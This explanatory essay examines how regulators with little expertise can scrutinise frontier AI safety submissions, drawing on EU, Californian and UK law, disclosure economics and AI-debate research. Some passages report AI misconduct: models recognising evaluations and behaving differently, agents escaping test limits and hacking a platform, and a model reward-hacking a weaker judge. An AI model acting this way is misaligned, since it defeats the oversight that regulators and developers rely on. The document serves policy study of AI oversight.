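# How Regulators Without Frontier Expertise Can Challenge AI Safety Submissions

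## What developers submit and who reviews it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, increasingly send governments documents arguing that those models are safe enough to use. The European Union and several US states require some of these documents by law. Companies cooperate voluntarily in the United Kingdom and at the federal level in the United States. The agencies that receive the documents usually have fewer experts than the companies, less access to the models and less time.

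An official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, might receive a long risk report about a model that will be on sale within days. The developer describes tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, lists the safeguards it has added, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can file the report, send questions, ask for access so that experts can test the model, or begin a procedure that may take the model off the market. Each step takes more staff and more justification than the one before. The developer chose and ran the tests, and it knows about any results it left out. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the developer knows facts relevant to safety that the regulator does not. The official cannot find those facts by reading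 the report more closely, because they are not in it.

### The documents

A safety submission is any document, whatever its legal name, that a developer gives a public body to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Four forms are common.

The most demanding submission is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The paper divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. In the example, the objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues from inability, meaning that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. The developer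 sets capability "red lines" and, as evidence that the model crosses none of them, offers test results, expert opinion on where the lines should lie and a report from outside attackers. The scope includes an expiry condition. The case allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training, but beyond that the developer must write a new one.

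The reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. In principle, this is a large advantage for a reviewer with little expertise. But Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective, although there is little empirical evidence either way.

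A safety framework is a company-wide policy in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, explains how it will measure them, and sets the thresholds above which it will add safeguards. It applies to every frontier model the company makes, so it contains no finding about any particular model. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer that proved it had followed its framework would still have to show why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

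A risk report describes what the developer tested on a single model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. Much of this material appears in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. California lets developers publish their legally required report as part of a system card, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In a risk report, a developer need not explain how its test results support the conclusion that the risk is low, although this reasoning is often what a reviewer would most like to challenge.

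The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to give the AI Office a model report that describes the model, gives their reasons for releasing it, and records how they identified, analysed and reduced its risks. Because it includes those reasons, a model report is closer to a safety case than an ordinary risk report is. But the developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an official who checks a report only against those criteria has accepted the most contestable part without examining it.

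These forms overlap, and one document can serve several readers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the European code and secondarily on California's law.

### Reviewers and deciders

Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the safety case, someone reviews it, and someone decides. Four kinds of body take part, and public discussion often fails to distinguish between them.

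The developer's internal reviewers have the most access, including to unpublished results and the people who ran the tests, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. An outside auditor is a separate organisation that examines the developer's claims, with access set by its contract or appointment. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without power to make or enforce rules. A regulator can require or prohibit actions within the limits of its statute, but may never have tested a model.

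The distinction matters most when a developer announces that a government institute tested its model before release, because readers may mistake testing for approval. The developer decides whether to release the model, even if the institute found serious problems.

### What checking takes

Technical capacity means the people, access, computing power, methods and time an agency needs to check a technical claim itself. An agency can have some of these without the others. A parliamentary committee calls Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. The AI Office has had broad rights of access since August 2026, but in the months before that it had only 40 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

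Computing power is easy to overlook because it looks like part of access. A tester whose connection to the model is slow or capped cannot run enough trials to find a rare failure. The Commission's detailed rules on evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, address this problem by letting it specify minimum performance, latency and throughput when it demands access to a model.

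Sometimes neither developers nor regulators have the methods they need. In *Safety cases at AISI*, written in 2024, the AI Security Institute judged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those then available, because every approach rested on open scientific questions. Even a well-equipped agency can run out of time. California's law allows a developer to publish its report when it deploys the model, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and an official who first reads it then is too late to influence the release.

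### Adversarial review and other checks

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and cites a low score on a test of laboratory knowledge. An official could examine that claim in several ways.

In a completeness check, a clerk with a list can confirm that the report has a section on biological risk and that the section contains what the rules require. In a compliance audit, the reviewer asks whether the developer ran the test its own framework promised, on the right version of the model, and acted on the result. A replication repeats the test to see whether the score is the same. The developer's claim about biological risk could pass all three checks and still be false. The test may measure textbook knowledge when novices fail because they lack practical troubleshooting skills. The testers may not have tried hard enough to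 draw out what the model can do. The model may have recognised that it was being tested (which researchers call evaluation awareness) and behaved differently.

In adversarial review, the reviewers' task is to find defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an inference. They may combine these into a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not shown the system to be safe. They may also use a red team, a group that attacks or stresses the system to find failures its makers missed. The AI Security Institute observed that a red team's failure to find problems counts in favour of safety only if there is separate reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed.

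The other checks are still useful. They take little effort, and a missing section or an untested model version is a good reason to send a report back. But an agency that runs only these checks has confirmed only that the developer followed a procedure. Whether it can go further depends partly on the law.

### Legal powers in December 2026

| Receiving body | Demand evidence? | Test the model? | Stop a release? |
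|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes | Yes, on stated grounds | Yes, on stated grounds |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only the reports the law lists | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | If the developer agrees | No |
| US federal government | No | If the developer agrees | No |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also address large-scale harms. These include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*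 (2026). These providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Providers need not follow the Code of Practice and may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). However, Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

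Three articles contain the European Commission's powers. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation a provider has drawn up and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fines for misleading answers are useful to a reviewer with little expertise, because a developer takes a legal risk if it answers a precise question evasively.

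*Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the board of member state representatives, to evaluate a model if the documents prove insufficient or in order to investigate a systemic risk. Under the July 2026 regulation, access may extend to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer doesn't learn what the regulator is looking for. It may also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

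Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The July regulation adds a quicker route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement.

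Developers still need no licence or other consent to release a model, and they can go ahead unless the Commission finds grounds to act and can defend them. The procedure therefore lacks the presumption of danger built into a safety case. The Commission's powers to investigate are also limited. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, which predates the July regulation, points out that the act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority.

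The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. These questions are mostly about a company's practices. They can help the Commission challenge a particular safety claim later, but they do not yet challenge one.

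Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the Commission's information requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) report more than 30 recipients for the safety and copyright questions combined. Euractiv gives that number for the copyright questions alone, and quotes Virkkunen's explanation that the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and a fine may follow.

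The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal exchanges with providers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves formal requests and its other powers for cases where these fall short. Such talks can be quick and candid, but outsiders see little of what the officials asked or accepted.

### California, New York and Illinois

California chose to regulate through disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), a large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on a new model. In that report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets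 and security-sensitive details, but PolicyRisk says they must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another written schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Outside experts therefore have no right to read the incident reports and check them for flaws.

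SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand the data behind a summary, test a model or delay a release, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own risk management practices and empowering government bodies to verify what they report. The paper also concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests that the verification part of the design is so far less developed than the trust part.

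California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same paper. Where those frameworks follow SB 53, state agencies will also receive disclosures but will be unable to test the model or hold back its release.

### The United Kingdom and the US federal government

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' permission, and a developer may refuse access, decline to report an incident or release a model over the institute's objections.

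That arrangement came under pressure after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A second House of Commons committee gave its own answer on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

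1. no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory powers for model access;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. insufficient controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release;
5. no required safety evidence before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights;
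9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The first gap, the lack of a threshold for acceptable risk, may be the most awkward for someone challenging a safety submission. Access and testing can establish what a model does, but without a threshold, a reviewer who finds a danger has no agreed standard for judging whether it is too great, and the developer's own standard applies by default. The committee held that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

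Federal testing in the United States is voluntary too. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News. At that point the public could not check what developers had agreed to submit, or what the government would do if a test went badly.

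## When a less expert reader can rely on interested parties

An official who cannot test a model has to rely on people who want a particular decision. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s and have found conditions under which a decision-maker who knows very little can still learn everything from a better-informed party with a stake in the outcome. The conditions are strict, but most concern things a regulator can check, and a few concern things it can change.

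### One party with evidence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, published the basic result in 1981. In the setting of this topic, suppose that a model's true safety is a number from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (very safe), and that the regulator knows only that every number is equally likely. The developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. The result needs four premises:

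1. The developer knows its own number, and the regulator knows that it does.
2. The evidence is verifiable. The developer can withhold its result but cannot forge one, perhaps because an auditor would notice or a court would punish it.
3. Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
4. The regulator understands the developer's motive and takes it into account when it receives no result.

Suppose that only developers scoring above 90 publish. The silent ones then average 45, so a regulator will guess 45 for any developer that doesn't publish. Any silent developer scoring above 45 therefore does better by publishing. Once they have all published, the remaining silent developers average 22.5, which gives those between 22.5 and 45 a reason to publish too, and this continues until the cutoff for publishing reaches zero.

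Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, proves the result by contradiction. If the regulator estimated that silent developers scored P, a value above the lowest possible score, every developer above P would disclose. The silent ones would then all score P or below and average less than P, so the regulator's estimate would be too high.

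This helps an agency with few experts, because the official only has to treat a missing result as the worst possible result, which requires no knowledge of biology or computer security. The presumption of danger built into a safety case works the same way.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the economist Ronald Dye examines why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's earnings. His model drops the assumption that managers always have information. Sometimes a manager has no forecast and cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for one with none.

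Suppose that the developer has a test result only half the time. The regulator knows this but cannot tell which half it is dealing with. There will be some threshold T below which a developer hides its result. A developer exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T has to equal the average score of all the silent developers. Some of these have no result, and they average 50. The others are hiding results between 0 and T, and they average T/2. If p is the chance of having no result, then

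T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)].

With p at one half, this reduces to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is about 41.4. Developers hide every result below that threshold, and even a regulator who reasons perfectly cannot get developers to disclose them. About 71 per cent of developers say nothing, and roughly three in ten of those are concealing a bad result. If the regulator assumes the worst about all the silent developers, it will be wrong about most of them. If it assumes the average, it treats a developer hiding a score of 5 the same as one that never ran the test.

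Even when there is little doubt that a developer has a result, the lowest scores stay hidden, and they belong to the models a regulator most needs to hear about. In this example, developers withhold scores below T = 100√p / (1 + √p), where p is the probability that a developer lacks a result. Scores below 24 stay hidden if one developer in ten lacks a result, and scores below 9 stay hidden even if only one in a hundred does.

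A regulator can make silence informative again by legally requiring every developer to run a specified evaluation. No developer could then plausibly claim to have no result, so withholding one would be strong evidence that it was bad. A narrower step is to ask whether the developer ran any test of a given kind, and how many times. A developer that would otherwise have left the matter out must then admit to the test or lie, and in the EU a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

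Heavier penalties for concealment do not always produce more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. When either the damages or the chance of being caught increases, the seller discloses less often. Presumably buyers will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about if they expect to be compensated should it disappoint. A fine paid to the state does not compensate buyers, so the result does not carry over directly to AI regulation, but it is a reason not to assume that larger penalties will lead to more disclosure.

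### Other ways disclosure fails

Disclosure may harm the developer. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that such harm stops the unravelling even if everyone knows the developer has the evidence. In the example above, if publishing does the developer harm equivalent to 10 points, because it reveals a trade secret or a method of attack, results below 20 stay hidden. Smith cites research finding that firms frequently redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. An agency can reduce this harm by promising confidentiality, as California does for incident reports, but outside critics then cannot see the evidence either.

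Selective testing is harder to deal with, because every document the developer hands over may be accurate. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be correct, but the salesman chose the comparison. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one version of a safety test. A developer that tries ten independent versions has an 89 per cent chance of at least one pass to report. An auditor can confirm that the reported test took place and that the score is right, but confirming that there were no other tests would require the developer's computing logs, or a rule that developers register tests before running them. Chemical companies have similarly withheld unfavourable studies.

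The official may also be unable to interpret the evidence. A generalist may have to take the developer's word for what a log of a model's behaviour shows, even when a specialist would accept the log as proof. Readers who cannot check a claim will discount it, knowing that the developer would have made it even if it were false, and this hurts developers whose models really are safe. Technical capacity therefore lets a regulator use a larger share of what developers say, as well as catch those who lie.

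Finally, the developer may not know the answer. Its engineers may have missed a dangerous capability, or a model that recognises tests may have misled them as well. Disclosure rules cannot reveal what nobody knows, and a regulator who assumes the worst when a developer is silent will still learn nothing from one that is mistaken.

Companies sometimes behave better than this theory predicts. Smith reports a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that standard disclosure models cannot explain how often managers release unfavourable forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits from investors who learn the news late. AI developers also have reputations to protect, so a regulator can reasonably hope that they will volunteer some bad news, but it cannot know how much they have withheld.

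### Two parties who want opposite things

An official might do better by hearing from someone who wants the opposite decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because its scepticism is enough to bring them out. For an unsophisticated one, competition is generally not enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

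An unsophisticated judge, in this sense, learns only what someone presents and infers nothing from silence. Suppose that a developer and a critic both know the full facts about a model and can prove them. The critic will present them if the judge is about to approve a model that the facts show should be refused, and the developer will present them if the judge is about to refuse one that the facts would clear. Because one party always gains by correcting a wrong decision, the judge reaches the same decision as with full information.

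Interested parties must disagree about the specific decision the regulator is making. Two AI companies may compete fiercely for customers and still both want a regulator to accept a weak test for biological risk, because both intend to use it. Lying must also be hard. Vaccari (2023) observes that a decision-maker can rely on two opposed and well-informed parties when misreporting is prohibitively difficult. If it is only moderately difficult, the decision-maker learns only part of the truth.

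Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will find the facts. Their answer supports paying two biased people instead of one neutral investigator, even though this looks wasteful.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model. The decision-maker cannot verify how hard anyone worked, so it can tie pay only to its final decision. Suppose an agency may approve an AI system, refuse it, or keep it in a limited trial. Evidence of safety alone leads to approval, and evidence of danger alone leads to refusal. Evidence on both sides cancels out, so the system stays in the trial, as it does when there is no evidence. Each search takes the investigator some effort and has an even chance of finding something.

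If the agency pays a neutral investigator whenever the evidence moves its decision, one search gives the investigator a 50 per cent chance of payment. Searching on both sides gives the same chance, because the decision moves only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds work without making payment more likely, so the investigator will not do it. The agency could also pay the investigator when the outcome is the limited trial, but that outcome is no more likely after two searches than after one, and an investigator who did nothing would be paid the same.

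Now suppose the agency hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens one time in four, so a prize of four times the cost of a search is just enough to make searching worthwhile. Both advocates then search, and on average the agency pays no more than the searches cost. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, adds that agents who already care about the outcome are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. This suggests that an agency recruiting critics need not screen out those who distrust the industry, as long as their job is to produce evidence and someone else makes the decision.

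Beniers and colleagues consider whether advocates should search for evidence at the same time or in turn. If both search at once and one finds strong evidence early, the other can hope only for a draw and may give up. To keep the second advocate searching, the agency must reward draws, and it ends up overpaying. If one side goes first, the agency can set the other's reward after seeing what the first has found. This costs less but takes longer. European finance ministries already work this way when they look for cuts in budgets that spending ministries have submitted. Safety review naturally follows the same order, since the developer has to file before anyone can challenge the filing, but there is little time to reply if the model goes on sale within days.

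### When the developer holds the evidence and the money

The argument from competition holds only if every damaging fact is known to someone who wants it disclosed. In AI regulation, the people who want such facts disclosed, such as campaigners and academic critics, have usually not seen the internal results, and those who have seen them work for the developer. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that whether adding persuaders gives a decision-maker more information depends on what each persuader can reveal. Roughly, each must be able to supply alone whatever the others leave out, which a critic who has only the published report cannot do.

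A critic's silence is ambiguous for the same reason as a developer's in Dye's example. An outside group that raises no objection may have had no access to the model. Its silence, like a red team's failure to find problems, is weak evidence of safety until an official knows what the group could have seen.

Protecting whistleblowers partly solves the problem, because an employee who knows the facts can then act as a second informant. A regulator with the power to demand access can go further and give an outside team the same access to the model as the developer's own staff.

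In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the advocates work for the same decision-maker and have equal chances of success. Suppose instead that the developer has a 50 per cent chance of finding evidence for its side, while a critic without the model's weights or enough computing power has a 5 per cent chance. The agency can still raise the critic's reward until the search is worth doing, but it will get a tenth as much evidence for the same average spending. If the developer pays the critic, the reward depends on what the developer thinks of the work, so the contract no longer gives the critic a reason to oppose the developer.

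The scheme also works only if the regulator can act on the evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot delay a release, so an advocate would gain nothing by persuading it that a model was dangerous. The advocate would instead have to allege a violation of the law to the attorney general or take the argument to the public.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Economic theory assumes that judges can understand the evidence they receive. AI researchers have tested this assumption directly because people will need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

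In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge picks the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute, turn by turn, until it depends on one point that the judge can check, so they don't have to teach the judge the whole subject. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

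The 2018 paper proves a result about an idealised debate. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge limited to quick calculations (polynomial time) can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, so it probably extends far beyond what the judge could work out alone. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture, identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters with opposing answers chose them.

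*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known test with language models. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the most convincing, the judges became more accurate.

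The genuine quotations gave the judges in that experiment what economists call verifiable evidence. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, asked what happens without it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with letting the judge answer unaided. The judges were weaker language models, and the tasks included problems in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with the unaided judge, debate helped where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results on other tasks were mixed. So part of debate's early success probably came from giving the judge hidden evidence, and less of it from helping the judge to reason.

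Later work has examined when debate helps. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the finding in its title for subjective questions with no agreed answer. This gives some hope that sincere debaters have an advantage, although they can still be wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a situation closer to that of an official with a safety submission. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model, which can see the problem and the full solution, judges whether the solution is correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing the proposer alone. It made no difference in the other two.

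In the successful pairings, most of the gain came from judges accepting incorrect solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. According to Elasky and colleagues, a pairing succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judges merely summarised the critic's objection as one more opinion, and they checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is still sensible for an official who receives an objection to go back to the evidence. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

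In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge scored the solutions alone, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge scored highly, and its accuracy fell even as its scores rose. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, although a critic can also exploit the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent when the model was trained on the true answers.

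But in early runs the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They acknowledge that such a limit also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Regulators face the same trade-off with very long submissions, because a page limit would reduce padding but might also cut the evidence that matters.

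The strongest recent evidence about people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 non-experts to judge claims about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

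| What the human judges experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI expert arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Hearing a single expert did not help judges, and an official who reads only the developer's report is in the same position. Debate did help, but individual judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right three times in four, but they made up only about a quarter of the group. Discussion among the human judges brought no further improvement.

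The results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of the same model to reach a consensus, the outnumbered judge changed its answer 54 per cent of the time, and did so more often when it was right than when it was wrong. An agency that uses an AI assistant, or several copies of one, to do its reading should therefore test whether debate helps that assistant before relying on it.

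### Flaws that nobody can locate

All these experiments used questions with known answers and fairly short arguments. Safety submissions can be long, and length creates a problem that a better critic may not solve. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it had emerged in practice debates.

A debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can check one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the function together until they disagree only about which version of a library is running, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

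A dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. Suppose a developer splits the claim "this model cannot help with an attack" into several hundred technical sub-claims, at least one of which must be false. Both sides may know that the argument contains a flaw, but finding it could take more computation than either has. The critic cannot point to a bad step, so the judge must weigh a detailed case against a vague objection. If the judge sides with vague objections, critics can use them to defeat honest arguments too.

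One remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. An honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than the opponent. But having to document every step in advance removes the main attraction of debate for an official with little time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different contest, which shifts the burden to the party making the claim. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that choice in the next round. If neither side can find an error in the estimates, the estimator wins.

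This protects the judge from obfuscation, but some honest arguments will fail. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true, and each is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion has a 37 per cent chance of being true. If each step is 99.9 per cent likely, the chance is 90 per cent. No reviewer can reliably tell 99 from 99.9 per cent, so no reviewer can tell whether the conclusion is likely to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion, as when several overlapping tests support the same point. An honest prover with an unstable argument loses even if the argument is correct.

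The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. The proof still assumes that the estimator can use about as much computation as the prover. Few regulators could meet that condition unless the law let them run the developer's model as the estimator.

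Reviewers can apply this principle without the mathematics. They can state how confident they are in each main step of a submission, then ask the developer to choose the estimates it considers too low and supply more evidence for them. The reviewers don't have to find the mistake themselves. A counter-case doesn't have to identify one either, because it only has to show that the developer has not established safety.

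### The science court

The idea of formal contests between experts is older than AI debate. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz published "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment" in *Science*. He worried that governments were making decisions about technologies on the advice of scientists who had already taken sides. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political and moral ones, separate the advocates from the judges, and publish the judges' findings.

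The proposal became known as the science court. In 1976 a task force that Kantrowitz chaired, part of an advisory group to President Ford, described how an experiment would work. A case manager for each side would list the factual statements that side relied on. The opponent would accept or challenge each statement. A mediator would try to settle the challenges, and any still in dispute would go to cross-examination before a panel of judges. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, able to follow the evidence but with no stake in the dispute. They would rule only on the facts, and elected officials would decide what to do about them.

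The procedure could have given officials a short list of agreed facts and shown them clearly what was still in dispute. It attracted support in Washington, and scientists, lawyers and officials discussed it at a conference in Virginia that September, but no government ever set it up.

Many critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. Someone has to choose which questions go to the court and how much evidence counts as proof, and those choices can decide the result. Others feared that a published verdict would make an unsettled scientific question look settled, or that cross-examination would reward skill in argument.

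The science court also depended on the parties' consent. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota suggested one for a dispute over the health effects of a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the line also objected to its route and questioned whether the state needed it, so a ruling on health alone would not have settled their complaint. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the utilities finished the line. A developer whose model is already on sale likewise has little reason to agree to such a hearing, unless a regulator can keep the model off the market until the hearing ends.

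## Drug approval: what a well-staffed reviewer catches and misses

Unlike the science court, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market until the company has answered its questions. It also employs physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists to check what companies submit. Its successes and failures are a useful guide to what an AI agency with fewer staff and weaker powers can expect.

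Congress expanded the FDA's powers after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that a 1938 law then made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness too. Since then companies have also needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas under the 1938 law they could start selling if the agency didn't object in time.

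### How the FDA reviews a drug

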